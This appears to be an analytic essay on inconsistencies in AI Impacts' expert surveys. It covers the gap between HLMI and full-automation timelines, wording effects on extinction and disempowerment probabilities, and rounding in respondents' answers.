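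Some respondents may have sound beliefs that they express badly. A researcher who thinks there is a 15% chance that HLMI never arrives can't give a date by which it is 90% likely, and one with a good sense of the timing may still be poor at translating it into percentages. If this were the main problem, people would probably correct their answers once they saw what those answers implied in the other format. ESPAI respondents can't do this because they enter three numbers and never see the probability curve fitted to them.

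The design also gives each person only one format, so it can't show whether individuals contradict themselves. The gap could come from a moderate shift in everybody's answers or a very large one in some people's. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, used a design that could distinguish these possibilities. They recruited 1,147 people online for seven surveys. The first and fifth asked the same two sets of forecasting questions, with the formats reversed. Repeating this with AI researchers, and then asking them to reconcile their answers, would help distinguish a badly expressed belief from a vague one.

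For now, vague beliefs seem the best explanation for most respondents' answers. Someone who thinks HLMI is probably a few decades away could write 20 years or 40 without feeling that they had changed their mind. Vagueness would also explain why the groups agreed at 50% probability about truck drivers but not about AI researchers. It doesn't explain why the group asked for percentages consistently gave later forecasts, which must be partly due to the question formats. The result for subjective experience also fits this explanation poorly, because that milestone is surely no easier to date. Still, the 2023 answers are better evidence that researchers expect HLMI within decades than that they expect it in 2047 rather than 2040 or 2057. Even the expectation of HLMI within decades depends on asking about tasks instead of occupations.

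## Tasks, occupations and other timeline answers that conflict

ESPAI respondents also give conflicting answers about different events that should logically come in a fixed order, especially HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL). If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. FAOL should then arrive no later than HLMI, so for any year t, P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t). The wording should make FAOL slightly earlier still, because HLMI requires machines that "can" do the work, while FAOL only requires that people "could" build them.

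Respondents put FAOL far later in every wave:

| Wave | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

At even odds, the gap is 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. (For FAOL in 2016, Grace and colleagues print 2138 in a table but 2136 in the text. The original paper has 122 years in the body and a rounded 120 in the abstract, which probably explains the difference.)

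The team did not intend the gap between the FAOL and HLMI answers. In the 2016 paper, Grace and colleagues called the FAOL question "logically similar" to the HLMI question and listed it as another way of eliciting an HLMI forecast. After the 2023 wave, they called the gap surprising and said they did not know what caused it.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL also appears in the unprocessed 2023 answers in Adamczewski's analysis, so curve-fitting did not create it either. People who answered in years gave a median of 20 years until an even chance of HLMI and 70 years until an even chance of FAOL. People who answered in percentages gave a median chance within 20 years of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The gap appears in both answer formats and is larger than the difference between them. In 2016 it also appeared in groups with very different expectations. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected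 HLMI in 30 years and FAOL in 104, while those who had studied in North America expected HLMI in 74 years and FAOL in 169.

### Testing the explanations against the wording

Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People dating FAOL could allow for wars, pandemics or a ban on AI research, which would make their dates later. In the percentages format, the mean chance of arrival within 10 years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. If we assume, as a rough calculation, that the two are the same event and that a disruption would prevent it, then 6.0% = q × 18.3%, where q is the chance that no disruption occurs. This makes q about 33%, so respondents would have to expect a major disruption within ten years with a probability of about 67%. If a disruption would only make the event less likely, the figure would have to be higher.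 The same calculation for 20 years gives 65%, which would put practically all the risk of disruption in the first decade. Few researchers can have believed that, so the clause probably explains only a small part of the gap.

Respondents may also have estimated when machines would be adopted rather than when they would be feasible. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues say that testing the questions made this misreading seem possible. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but in the FAOL version it is part of the definition of an automatable occupation, and respondents answer several questions about particular occupations before they reach the FAOL question. AI Impacts (2022) ended the FAOL question in its questionnaire by asking in how many years respondents expected "full automation of labor". Anyone who had forgotten the instruction by then could easily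 have taken that phrase to mean workplaces without people.

This can't be the main cause, though. Respondents also gave later dates for two occupations, surgeon and AI researcher, than for HLMI, and they gave those dates much closer to the instruction. If their answers were about adoption, they would also have to think that employers will keep hiring people for about seventy years after machines can do every job better and more cheaply.

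A third possibility is that people picture physical work when they think about occupations but only mental work when they think about tasks. The HLMI definition covers "every task", including physical ones, but a hurried reader could miss that. If physical work explained the later FAOL dates, respondents should expect physical tasks to take a very long time to automate. But in 2023 they expected machines to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, seven years before HLMI.

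Respondents mostly named non-manual jobs as the last to be automated. The team sorted their answers using O*NET, a database of occupations. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical" with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners and technical staff (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). Surgery requires dexterity, but most of these jobs do not, and respondents expected AI researchers' jobs to last longer than surgeons'.

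"Task" may instead suggest something narrow and well specified, while an occupation also includes open-ended responsibilities. The respondents' forecasts about their own profession fit this account. They gave even odds that within 19 years a machine could take a one-sentence research question, conduct a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. Yet they expected AI researchers to be fully automated only after HLMI, and so more than 24 years away. A researcher also chooses which questions are worth asking, supervises students and decides when to abandon a project. Someone could reasonably think that machines will write good papers long before they do all of that. But human workers also choose research questions, so doing so is a task under the literal definition of HLMI. On this account, the people who answered the HLMI question were not forecasting HLMI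 as AI Impacts defines it.

The questions shown beforehand may also explain the gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates. Everyone who dated FAOL had just considered four occupations and then tried to think of one even harder to automate. After dating that occupation, they could hardly give an earlier date for FAOL. People who dated HLMI were not prompted to look for the hardest case.

Changes between waves support this. Among people who answered in years, the average date for an even chance of FAOL, excluding the most extreme answers, came 37.5 years closer between 2022 and 2023. The date for the "final" occupation came 31.7 years closer and the date for HLMI only 12.5, while the date for truck drivers hardly moved. The FAOL answers seem to follow those about the final occupation, although the margins of error are wide (13 to 62 years for FAOL and 5 to 59 for the final occupation).

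Easy examples might similarly make HLMI seem closer, since respondents expect AI to do most of the survey's narrow tasks within ten years. But they can't explain the 77-year gap between the two forecasts in 2016, because the HLMI questions came near the start of that survey and the narrow tasks near the end.

A survey by Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, helps to separate the effect of asking about occupations from the effect of asking about all of them. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, Walsh asked experts when computers would be able to do most occupations at least as well as an ordinary person. The AI experts' median date for a 50% chance was 2061, the same as ESPAI's 2016 date for HLMI, and the robotics experts' was 2065. Asking about occupations is therefore not enough to push forecasts into the next century. It probably matters more whether respondents have the last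 few occupations in mind. The match with HLMI is also suspicious, because doing "every task better and more cheaply" is a much higher bar than doing most occupations as well as a typical human. Some ESPAI respondents may have read "every" as something like "most".

The most likely explanation is a combination of the last two. People estimating a date for HLMI think of a very capable machine and don't check it against the hardest work they can imagine, while the FAOL questions make people do that. If so, the FAOL answers involve more thought about what full automation would require. That does not make their dates reliable, because many of them lie beyond the survey's longest horizon and the forecast has been unstable. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023, while the HLMI forecast moved by one year and then by 13.

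AI Impacts could separate the effect of the wording from that of the examples by randomizing both. Some people would estimate a date for HLMI after considering the occupations, and others would estimate one for FAOL without them. If the examples cause the difference, the dates should depend on whether people considered the occupations, not on the milestone's name.

### "Every task" before some of the tasks

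A new item in the 2023 survey supports the suspicion that respondents read "every task" loosely. It described a machine that is given several famous open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solves one of them without further human input. The forecast for an even chance of this was 27 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI. Taken literally, respondents expected machines to be able to do every task three years before they could solve one of these problems.

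The definition of feasibility makes the conflict slightly worse because it allows for development time, which the definition of HLMI does not. A narrow task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to, so a task can be feasible some months before any machine performs it.

There are two good defenses of the respondents' answers. First, HLMI requires machines to outdo human workers, and when the survey ran, no human had solved the problems on such a list. A machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail at a problem that none of them would have solved for another century. Second, the difference is small and only around 250 people estimated a date for each narrow task, so it may be due to chance.

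Neither reply explains the answers about occupations. People already work as surgeons and AI researchers, so a machine that outdoes human workers at every task must be able to do their jobs. The later dates for these jobs are therefore better evidence of a conflict than the mathematics problem. AI researchers also know their own occupation better than any other on the list, yet their answers about it are among the hardest to reconcile with their answers about HLMI. In the years format, more people skipped the question about AI researchers than any other in the survey, although 90% of those who saw it answered.

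### Forecasts from progress in one's own subfield

ESPAI also estimates the time to human-level performance without asking for a date. Respondents name the area of AI they have worked in longest, give the number of years, and estimate what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. The team then assumes that progress continues at the same rate. If a researcher's area has covered a quarter of the distance in 5 years, the full distance takes 5 / 0.25 = 20 years, of which 15 remain.

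In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, which Grace and colleagues note is not far from the 24 years for HLMI and much shorter than the 93 years for FAOL. They regard 19 years as an overestimate, because 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. The figure may also be too high because the formula in the paper divides time by the fraction of progress, which gives the total time needed, and Grace and colleagues do not mention subtracting the years already worked. If they did not subtract them, the true projection is several years shorter.

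This method relies on what researchers have seen in their own areas, which they are more likely to have thought about than the automation of all human work. Its 19-year projection does not clearly support the HLMI date, although it is closer to that date than to the FAOL date. The projection is for the median area, while HLMI and FAOL both depend on the slowest kind of work. If half of all areas need more than 19 years, it would be odd for machines to master every task only five years later. A very late FAOL date would be compatible with a few areas lagging far behind the rest.

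Grace and colleagues point out that the areas don't correspond neatly to tasks. Some, such as speech recognition, are kinds of work, while others, such as reinforcement learning, are methods. One successful method could automate everything while the others remain far from human level, so the projections can't show which of the two forecasts is right. But many researchers' estimates of progress in their own areas imply human-level performance within a couple of decades, which makes it less likely that the HLMI group's answers were arbitrary.

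### Impossible answers

Some answers contradict themselves, as when someone gives a milestone a lower chance of happening within 20 years than within 10. In 2023, 2,752 people gave 17,793 answers about the dates of milestones, and the team dropped 555 of those answers, or about 3%, because the probabilities fell over time. The paper puts the number of people who gave such answers at 206 in one place and 196 in another, a little over 7% of respondents either way. In 2022 the team dropped 92 of 5,218 answers, from 38 of 711 people, for the same reason.

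The 206 people gave an average of 2.7 impossible answers each, which suggests misunderstanding more than typing errors. Some of them may have thought they had to divide 100% among the periods. A person who writes 50%, 30% and 20% for 10, 20 and 50 years could mean that the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving in the first decade, 30% in the second and 20% in the three after that. That belief is coherent, but it does not answer the question. The team evidently had this mistake in mind, because it also dropped 117 answers that added up to 100%, all from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere.

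The check can't catch everyone who made the mistake. Somebody who expects a milestone to arrive late might divide the 100% into 20%, 30% and 50%, which looks like a valid answer because the numbers rise. The analysis would then record a 50% chance within 50 years for a person who meant to express certainty. Such errors make some forecasts in the percentages format too late, though the low rate of impossible answers suggests they are too rare to change the overall results.

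A 3% error rate suggests that respondents were paying basic attention, but little else. Someone who gives rising probabilities for HLMI could still contradict themselves when estimating a date for FAOL.

### What conflicts between groups can prove

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned some people to a question about HLMI and others to one about FAOL, so respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves. Because the assignment was random, we can still estimate how many would have given conflicting dates. In the years format, at least 85% of the HLMI group put a 50% chance of HLMI no more than 50 years away, while at least half of the FAOL group put a 50% chance of FAOL 70 or more years away. If everyone had answered both questions in separate surveys, at least 35% (85% + 50% − 100%) would therefore have dated FAOL 20 or more years after HLMI.

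The 35% is a minimum, and the real share could be much higher. But it concerns what people would write on two separate occasions and does not show that any of them is incoherent. Some may use "task" in a narrow sense, so their two dates describe different events and can both be right. Others may have no settled view of either event and work out an answer to whichever question they receive. They would give conflicting answers without holding two conflicting beliefs at once. The data also can't show which people are in the 35%.

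Asking the same person both questions would help to distinguish these cases. If respondents gave the same date twice, that would show that people see the connection when they see both questions, and that the gap depends on seeing only one. If they gave FAOL a later date and explained that jobs involve more than tasks, both answers could be considered beliefs, though the HLMI answer would not be about "every task" as AI Impacts defines it. If they changed one of the dates when someone pointed out the conflict, that would show which date they had held less firmly. If they could not say which to change, they probably had no considered belief about either.

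The order and timing of the questions would affect the answers. People tend to become more consistent after seeing related ideas close together, as McGuire's students did, so asking both questions on one page could create agreement. Some respondents should therefore answer them weeks apart.

ESPAI already contains a partial test of this kind. The people who gave dates for FAOL also gave dates for four named occupations and for one they had chosen as likely to be among the last automated. FAOL can't come before any of these. In the published forecasts, it comes later than all four named occupations, but the paper does not report how many individuals gave dates that broke this order. Researchers could count them from the anonymized responses without a new survey. The 2022 questionnaire also included optional comment boxes after the FAOL question, where people could explain how they had interpreted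 the questions and which considerations had been important. These comments could show directly whether they were thinking of adoption, physical work or a particular job.

### Pooling the two questions

Adamczewski proposes treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combining the answers. Because more people answered the HLMI question, he resamples the FAOL answers until both questions have equal weight, then takes the median probability for each year. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance that automating "all tasks or occupations" will be feasible by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

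His main reason is that readers will remember one headline figure whatever the researchers publish, and separate results let writers choose the one they prefer. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The usual claim that researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 therefore leaves out the same survey's FAOL forecast of 2116.

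Pooling corrects this bias but hides the conflict that caused it. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, combining the answers averages out an effect of wording, and 2073 is a reasonable compromise. If respondents understood them as different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either. The date also depends on weighting the two questions equally. Weighting respondents equally instead would move it closer to the HLMI forecast, because more than twice as many people gave dates for HLMI as for FAOL.

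The pooled curve also makes it harder to see how people disagree. Adamczewski found that the FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, while the HLMI forecasts never divide so sharply. He advises against reducing the results to a single year, and his preferred graph shows the middle half of the individual forecasts, which for 2048 runs from 1% to 60%. Some of that range reflects real disagreement between researchers, but some exists only because half the weight comes from people who answered a different question.

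## Extinction and disempowerment: four questions compared

People who expect full automation of labor decades after HLMI may just have a looser idea of "task" than AI Impacts does. That explanation is weaker for answers to ESPAI's questions about human extinction, because three of those questions differ by only a phrase.

Everyone in the 2023 survey got the general item on HLMI's long-run impact, whose worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end of the survey, AI Impacts randomly gave each person one of three more specific questions:

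- The broad question, about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity
- The control question, about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems"
- The 100-year question, which is the broad question with "within the next 100 years" added

About half of the respondents got the broad question and a quarter got each of the others. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, explains that the general item had come to seem ambiguous about how bad the worst outcomes were. The 2022 survey therefore added the broad and control questions, and the 100-year question followed in 2023.

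Every outcome that counts under the control question or the 100-year question also counts under the broad question. If humanity dies out because people lose control of advanced AI, or if AI causes extinction within 100 years, then AI advances have caused human extinction. By the rules of probability, P(control) ≤ P(broad) and P(100-year) ≤ P(broad). No such rule connects the control and 100-year questions, since people could lose control of AI and die out in 200 years, or cause extinction next year using AI that they fully control.

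| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General item, worst outcome | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| General item, worst outcome | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Broad | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | under 50% |
| Broad | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | at least 50% |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
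| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The two inexact shares for 2022 follow from the medians. In the journal article, Grace and colleagues describe the 2023 shares for the specific questions as "greater than 10%" in the text but "10% or higher" in a figure. The figure's wording must be right, because if 51% of people had answered more than 10% to the control question, its median would be above 10%, not 10%.

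### Whether chance explains the conflict

The control question had a higher median and mean than the broad question in both years, though they should have been lower. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) acknowledges this and suggests it could be noise, since different people answered the two questions. Grace called the result weird and noted that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

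Noise is no longer a good explanation for the gap between the means, though it was a reasonable one in 2022. That year the means differed by 4.8 points with a standard error of about 2.7, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. In 2023 the groups were several times bigger, and the means differed by 3.2 points. The standard deviations that Grace and colleagues report give a standard error of √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 points, so chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. Weighting the two years by their precision gives a difference of about 3.5 points and a p-value of about 0.002.

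The medians make the conflict look bigger than it is. The control question's median was 10%, twice the other median of 5%, but the share of people answering at least 10% was only about four percentage points higher for the control question, and that difference on its own could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06). If ten of the 661 people who answered the control question had written 5% instead of 10%, its median would have dropped below 10%. Because people prefer round numbers, few answers fall between 5% and 10%, so a median is unlikely to fall there either.

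Answers to the 100-year question were lower than answers to the broad question, as they should be. The share giving at least 10% was about six points lower (p ≈ 0.01) and the mean was 1.8 points lower (p ≈ 0.09). Respondents seem to have noticed the time limit and adjusted for it, which is some evidence that they were reading carefully. The size of the adjustment is also plausible, since the means, taken at face value, imply that about nine-tenths of the total risk falls in the next century, and most respondents expect HLMI well before it ends.

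### Why naming a cause might raise the estimate

AI Impacts also suggested that the representativeness heuristic might explain the high answers to the control question. People using this heuristic judge how probable something is by how well it fits a picture they have in mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used it to explain the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone. In their best-known example, they described a woman called Linda who had cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

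Another of their experiments is closer to ESPAI's design. Some people estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that deadly. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any flood the earthquake caused would also count as a flood in North America. Mentioning an earthquake gives people an explanation of how so many could drown. In the same way, "human inability to control" AI suggests how humanity could die out, while "future AI advances" leaves people to think of an explanation themselves.

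Tversky and Derek Koehler later expressed this idea mathematically in support theory. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), where s is support. A more detailed description of an event tends to have more support because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked.

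For example, suppose that "no catastrophe" has a support of 100. If the control question brings to mind evidence worth 24, the answer is 24/124, or about 19%. If the vaguer broad question brings to mind evidence worth only 19, the answer is 19/119, or about 16%. These invented amounts reproduce the survey's means. But for the broad question to bring to mind less evidence, many people who answered it must have given little thought to losing control of AI, although that is one of the most widely discussed ways in which AI could end humanity. Someone who had already worked through the possible causes would not need the reminder, so on this explanation the gap is evidence that some respondents were constructing an answer on the spot.

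The effect may be larger than 3.2 points, because if respondents saw several routes to catastrophe, consistent answers would average lower on the control question than on the broad one. Respondents do see other routes. Elsewhere in the survey, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. If respondents attributed three-quarters of the total risk to loss of control, the mean for the control question should have been about 12%, seven points below the actual 19.4%.

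Some respondents may instead have misread the control question, which is easy to take as asking how likely extinction would be if humans could not control AI. That probability can be much higher than the probability of extinction overall. If just 35 of the 661 respondents made this mistake and gave an answer 60 points higher than they otherwise would have, that would account for the whole difference in means. Others may have thought of loss of control as a human failure rather than an effect of AI advances, and so left it out when they answered the broad question.

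AI Impacts could check for the conditional reading by asking one group how likely humans are to lose control of advanced AI, and how likely extinction or disempowerment would be if they did. If the product of the two probabilities was well below 19%, the direct answers would probably include many misreadings or be inflated by the vivid wording. For now, it is about as plausible that a small minority misread the question as that a reminder slightly affected many people. Misreading by a small minority would reveal much less about what most respondents believe.

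### Two answers from the same people

The general item allows a stronger test of consistency because almost everyone who answered it also answered one of the three specific questions. In 2023, their mean answer was 9% on the general item and about 16.6% on the specific questions combined.

The general item has a lower figure than the broad question, although two features should make it higher. "Extremely bad" is a wider category than "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", since it could include a terrible war or a lasting dictatorship. The general item also tells people to assume that HLMI will exist, which should make an AI catastrophe more likely.

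The possibility of a catastrophe from AI that falls short of HLMI does not plausibly resolve the conflict. Suppose a respondent thinks HLMI has a 90% chance of ever existing and would carry a 9% risk of extinction or disempowerment. For the overall risk to be 16.2%, the risk without HLMI, x, would have to satisfy 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × x = 16.2%. This gives x = 81%, so weaker AI would have to be nine times as dangerous as HLMI.

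The published totals also set a minimum for how many people answered this way. About 1,230 people gave at least 10% on a specific question, but only about 1,030 gave at least 10% to the worst outcome on the general item. So at least 200 people, or roughly 8% of those who answered both, gave 10% or more to extinction or disempowerment and less than 10% to all extremely bad outcomes. The true number could be much higher, because this calculation misses anyone whose answer rose from 2% to 5% or from 10% to 30% between the general item and the specific question, and people whose answers fell below 10% cancel out people whose answers rose above it. A count from the anonymized responses would give the exact number.

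Some of these people may be consistent. A person could believe that machines will one day permanently make all the important decisions and that humans will be better off for it, and so count this as disempowerment but not as an extremely bad outcome. The survey's list of eleven worrying scenarios gives weak evidence of this attitude. The scenario in which AI systems with the wrong goals become powerful and reduce the role of humans in decisions ranked near the bottom for extreme concern. However, that scenario is milder than permanent and severe disempowerment, and people may have rated it low because they found it unlikely.

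The question format could also explain the difference. On the general item, respondents divide 100 points among disaster and four listed alternatives. On the specific questions, they enter a single number and no alternatives are listed. Support theory predicts a lower figure for disaster when the alternatives are spelled out. Respondents may also have become more worried during the survey, since the specific questions came near the end, after some respondents had answered questions about AI safety or about what AI systems will be like in 2043.

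None of these explanations fits the 2022 results well. The format and the wording about disempowerment were the same then, but the means for the general item and the broad question were close, at 14% and 15.7%. A year later the mean for the general item had fallen by five points, and the share giving at least 10% had fallen from 48% to 38%. If researchers had become less worried, answers to the broad question should have fallen too, but its mean rose by half a point, which is nearly three standard errors away from a five-point fall. Apparent trends in concern therefore depend on which question is used.

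AI Impacts warned respondents in the introduction to its 2022 questionnaire that many questions involved substantial uncertainties, and asked for their "current best guesses". It did not ask them to carefully reconcile their probabilities, so someone who writes 5% on one page and 10% a few pages later may have followed the instruction faithfully. Small changes like this are compatible with a real but vague belief that the risk is low without being negligible, though not with a settled belief in 5%.

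### How much the similar medians prove

AI Impacts draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same results. Its *FAQ* emphasizes that the survey asked about the issue in four ways and the median was always 5% or 10%, and it describes the finding of at least a 5% risk as robust across the variants. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that one badly worded question produced the headline figure. The specific questions do not mention HLMI or make people divide 100 points among five outcomes, but their medians are no lower.

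A median can stay the same while many answers change, though. On the general item in 2023, 42% of respondents answered below 5%, 38% answered 10% or above, and 20% fell in between. The median will stay in that middle group unless about 8 in every 100 respondents move from 5% or above to below 5%, or about 12 in every 100 move from below 10% to 10% or above. This is why the means for the general item and the broad question can differ by seven points while both medians are 5%. It also protects the median from many kinds of bias, including the loss of a few unworried respondents before the end of the survey.

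Similar answers are reassuring only if the questions should have similar answers. Someone with precise beliefs would give different probabilities for a catastrophe from any AI cause, from loss of control, and within a century. Respondents gave lower answers when the question set a 100-year limit, which suggests they do not simply write 5% for any remote disaster. But they did not give lower answers when the question specified loss of control, although they should have.

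AI Impacts also uses the subset rule to combine the questions. If some people give at least 5% for extinction or disempowerment at any time, others give at least 5% for the next 100 years, and others give at least 5% for loss of control alone, then the group should put the total risk at 5% or more. This reasoning is valid for a coherent group. But the median for the control question was 10%, so by the same reasoning the median for the broad question should be at least 10%, and it was 5%. AI Impacts can't consistently use the rule to support the lower figure and ignore it for the higher one.

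The claim of "at least 5%" is weak enough to fit the answers to every version of the question. Claims about how far above 5% the estimates are, or about which kind of catastrophe researchers consider most likely, depend much more on the wording.

### Extinction or disempowerment

None of the four questions is about extinction alone. AI Impacts included "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" because it wanted to cover any scenario that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. A respondent who answers 10% could therefore mean a 10% chance that everyone dies, or a 1% chance of that and a 9% chance that people live on with no say over their future.

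AI Impacts says it does not know how respondents divide the probability between extinction and disempowerment, but that some evidence suggests they assign only a small part of it to literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about issues other than extinction. AI Impacts therefore warns that simplifying the results to a "risk of extinction" can be misleading. It adds that people may think of different causes when they consider disempowerment than when they consider extinction.

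The general item is vaguer still. Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined involved extinction or similar disempowerment, because answers to the general item were close to those on the specific questions. Grace drew a similar conclusion in 2022, when the means for the general item and the broad question were nearly equal. But in 2023 the specific questions had much higher means than the general item, even though extinction or disempowerment cannot be more probable than the whole category of extremely bad outcomes. This inconsistency makes comparing the answers a poor way to estimate how much of that category involves extinction or disempowerment. Even if the inference were sound, it would only distinguish these two outcomes from lesser disasters, not from each other.

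This ambiguity may make people with firm views look inconsistent, because they can interpret "disempowerment" differently from one question to the next. It may also hide disagreement, since two researchers who both answer 5% might disagree about whether AI could kill everyone. Asking one random group about literal extinction and another about disempowerment without extinction would show how much each outcome contributes to the answers.

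### A lower figure from 2019

All four questions come from AI Impacts. A different team, Zhang and colleagues, included a version of the general item in a survey they ran in 2019 and early 2020, and found a median of 2% for "extremely bad" outcomes. The 373 respondents were authors from NeurIPS and ICML. ESPAI used the same conferences in 2016 and 2022 and found a median of 5% both times.

Most respondents to the 2019 survey got its less demanding definition, under which machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. It would be reasonable to consider weaker machines less dangerous. However, the people whom Zhang and colleagues recontacted from the 2016 survey got the original HLMI definition, and their overall expectations did not differ significantly from those of the new respondents. The definition therefore probably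 explains only part of the gap, although so few people were recontacted that a modest difference could have gone undetected.

The difference between the 2019 median of 2% and the higher 2023 median is unlikely to be a sampling accident. At least half of the 2019 respondents answered 2% or less, whereas only 42% of the 2023 respondents answered less than 5%. With groups of this size, the difference is almost three standard errors. Researchers may have become more worried between 2019 and 2023, but that would not explain why the median was also 5% in 2016.

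Zhang and colleagues found little change from 2016 when they combined all five outcomes into a single score, with "on balance good" counting as 1 and "more or less neutral" as 0. The average was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019 (p = 0.08). The fall in the median from 5% to 2% hardly affects this score, which depends mostly on the more likely outcomes. The fall need not reflect a large change of opinion, because it could come from a modest number of people choosing 1% or 2% instead of 5%, and few of them would have had a strong reason to prefer either answer.

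## Round numbers, fifty-fifty answers and very small probabilities

When people type a probability into an empty box, they favor a few round numbers, a pattern statisticians call heaping. For unlikely events, the most common answers are usually 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. A researcher who thinks AI is probably safe but can't rule out a disaster has no obvious reason to write 4% or 6%, so they write 5%. They might mean anything from about 3% to 7%, or they might mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about" without having considered whether the chance is closer to 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000.

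### Heaps in the ESPAI answers

Grace and colleagues report how many respondents reached certain thresholds, not how many wrote each number. Their figures for the worst outcome on the general item in 2023 divide the 2,704 answers into four bands:

| Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 42% |
| 5% to just under 10% | 20% |
| 10% to just under 25% | 28% |
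| 25% or more | 10% |

Most people in the 5–10% band presumably wrote exactly 5%. The share who wrote 0% for the worst outcome is uncertain but can be at most 36%, since 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcomes. In 2022 that share was 25%, according to Grace's summary of that wave.

The specific questions about extinction or disempowerment show the heaps more clearly. Grace and colleagues report the interquartile range for each, which is the distance between the answers a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranked list. It was 19 points for the broad question, 29 for the control question and 19.9 for the 100-year question, so some respondents evidently used decimals. The most obvious round numbers that fit these ranges are 1% and 20%, 1% and 30%, and 0.1% and 20%. If those are right, about a quarter of the people who got the broad or control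 question wrote 1% or less, and about a quarter of those who got the 100-year question wrote 0.1% or less.

Answers about timing follow the same pattern. Adamczewski lists the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of the probabilities people gave for HLMI and FAOL at each horizon. Of the 13 values above zero, 11 are multiples of 5. If respondents had no preference among whole numbers, only two or three would be.

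When answers cluster at round numbers, opinion can look more stable than it is. Grace and colleagues describe the answers about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up technological progress, as remarkably stable since 2016. In all three waves, the median chance of explosive progress was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years, and the median chance that machines would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI was 10%. But a median in the middle of a large cluster will stay there while many people change their minds, and when it moves, it jumps to the next cluster. The median chance of vastly superhuman machines within thirty years was the only one of these that moved, and it went straight from 50% to 60%.

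For the same reason, the 5% median has almost no sampling error. With 2,704 answers, the shares at or above 5% and 10% are each accurate to about two percentage points, so another sample of the same size from the same population would almost certainly have a median of 5% too. The median is this stable because so many respondents write 5%, and it would be just as stable if none of them could tell a 3% risk from a 7% one.

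Counting exactly how often each number appears would require the anonymized responses. AI Impacts has now published the results of the 2024 wave in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so a count covering several waves could show whether the clusters of identical answers stay the same size when the averages change.

### What a rounded answer can mean

A rounded answer can still be a considered one. Weather forecasters usually give the chance of rain in multiples of 10%, although they get it from detailed models. But people can make useful distinctions finer than that. When researchers rounded 764,448 geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments, the forecasts became less accurate. Those forecasters had practice, though, and most of their questions were settled within a year or so.

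In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed a way to infer how coarsely each person rounds. They used the Health and Retirement Study, which asks older Americans for the percentage chance of many events, such as living to a certain age or leaving an inheritance. Their method uses all of a person's answers to replace each one with an interval. If someone only answers 0%, 50% or 100%, their 50% could mean anything from 25% to 75%. If all their answers are multiples of 10, an answer of 10% means 5% to 15%. If they also use other multiples of 5, an answer of 10% means 7.5% to 12.5%. People who give numbers like 3% or 98% probably round to the nearest whole number, at least near the ends of the scale.

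ESPAI would suit this method because each respondent gives up to twenty numbers. A 5% from someone who elsewhere wrote 2% and 12% is more informative than a 5% from someone who used only multiples of 5. The intervals would also show that some differences between answers may come only from rounding. A person who thinks the risk is 6% will write 5% if they round to the nearest 5 and 10% if they round to the nearest 10.

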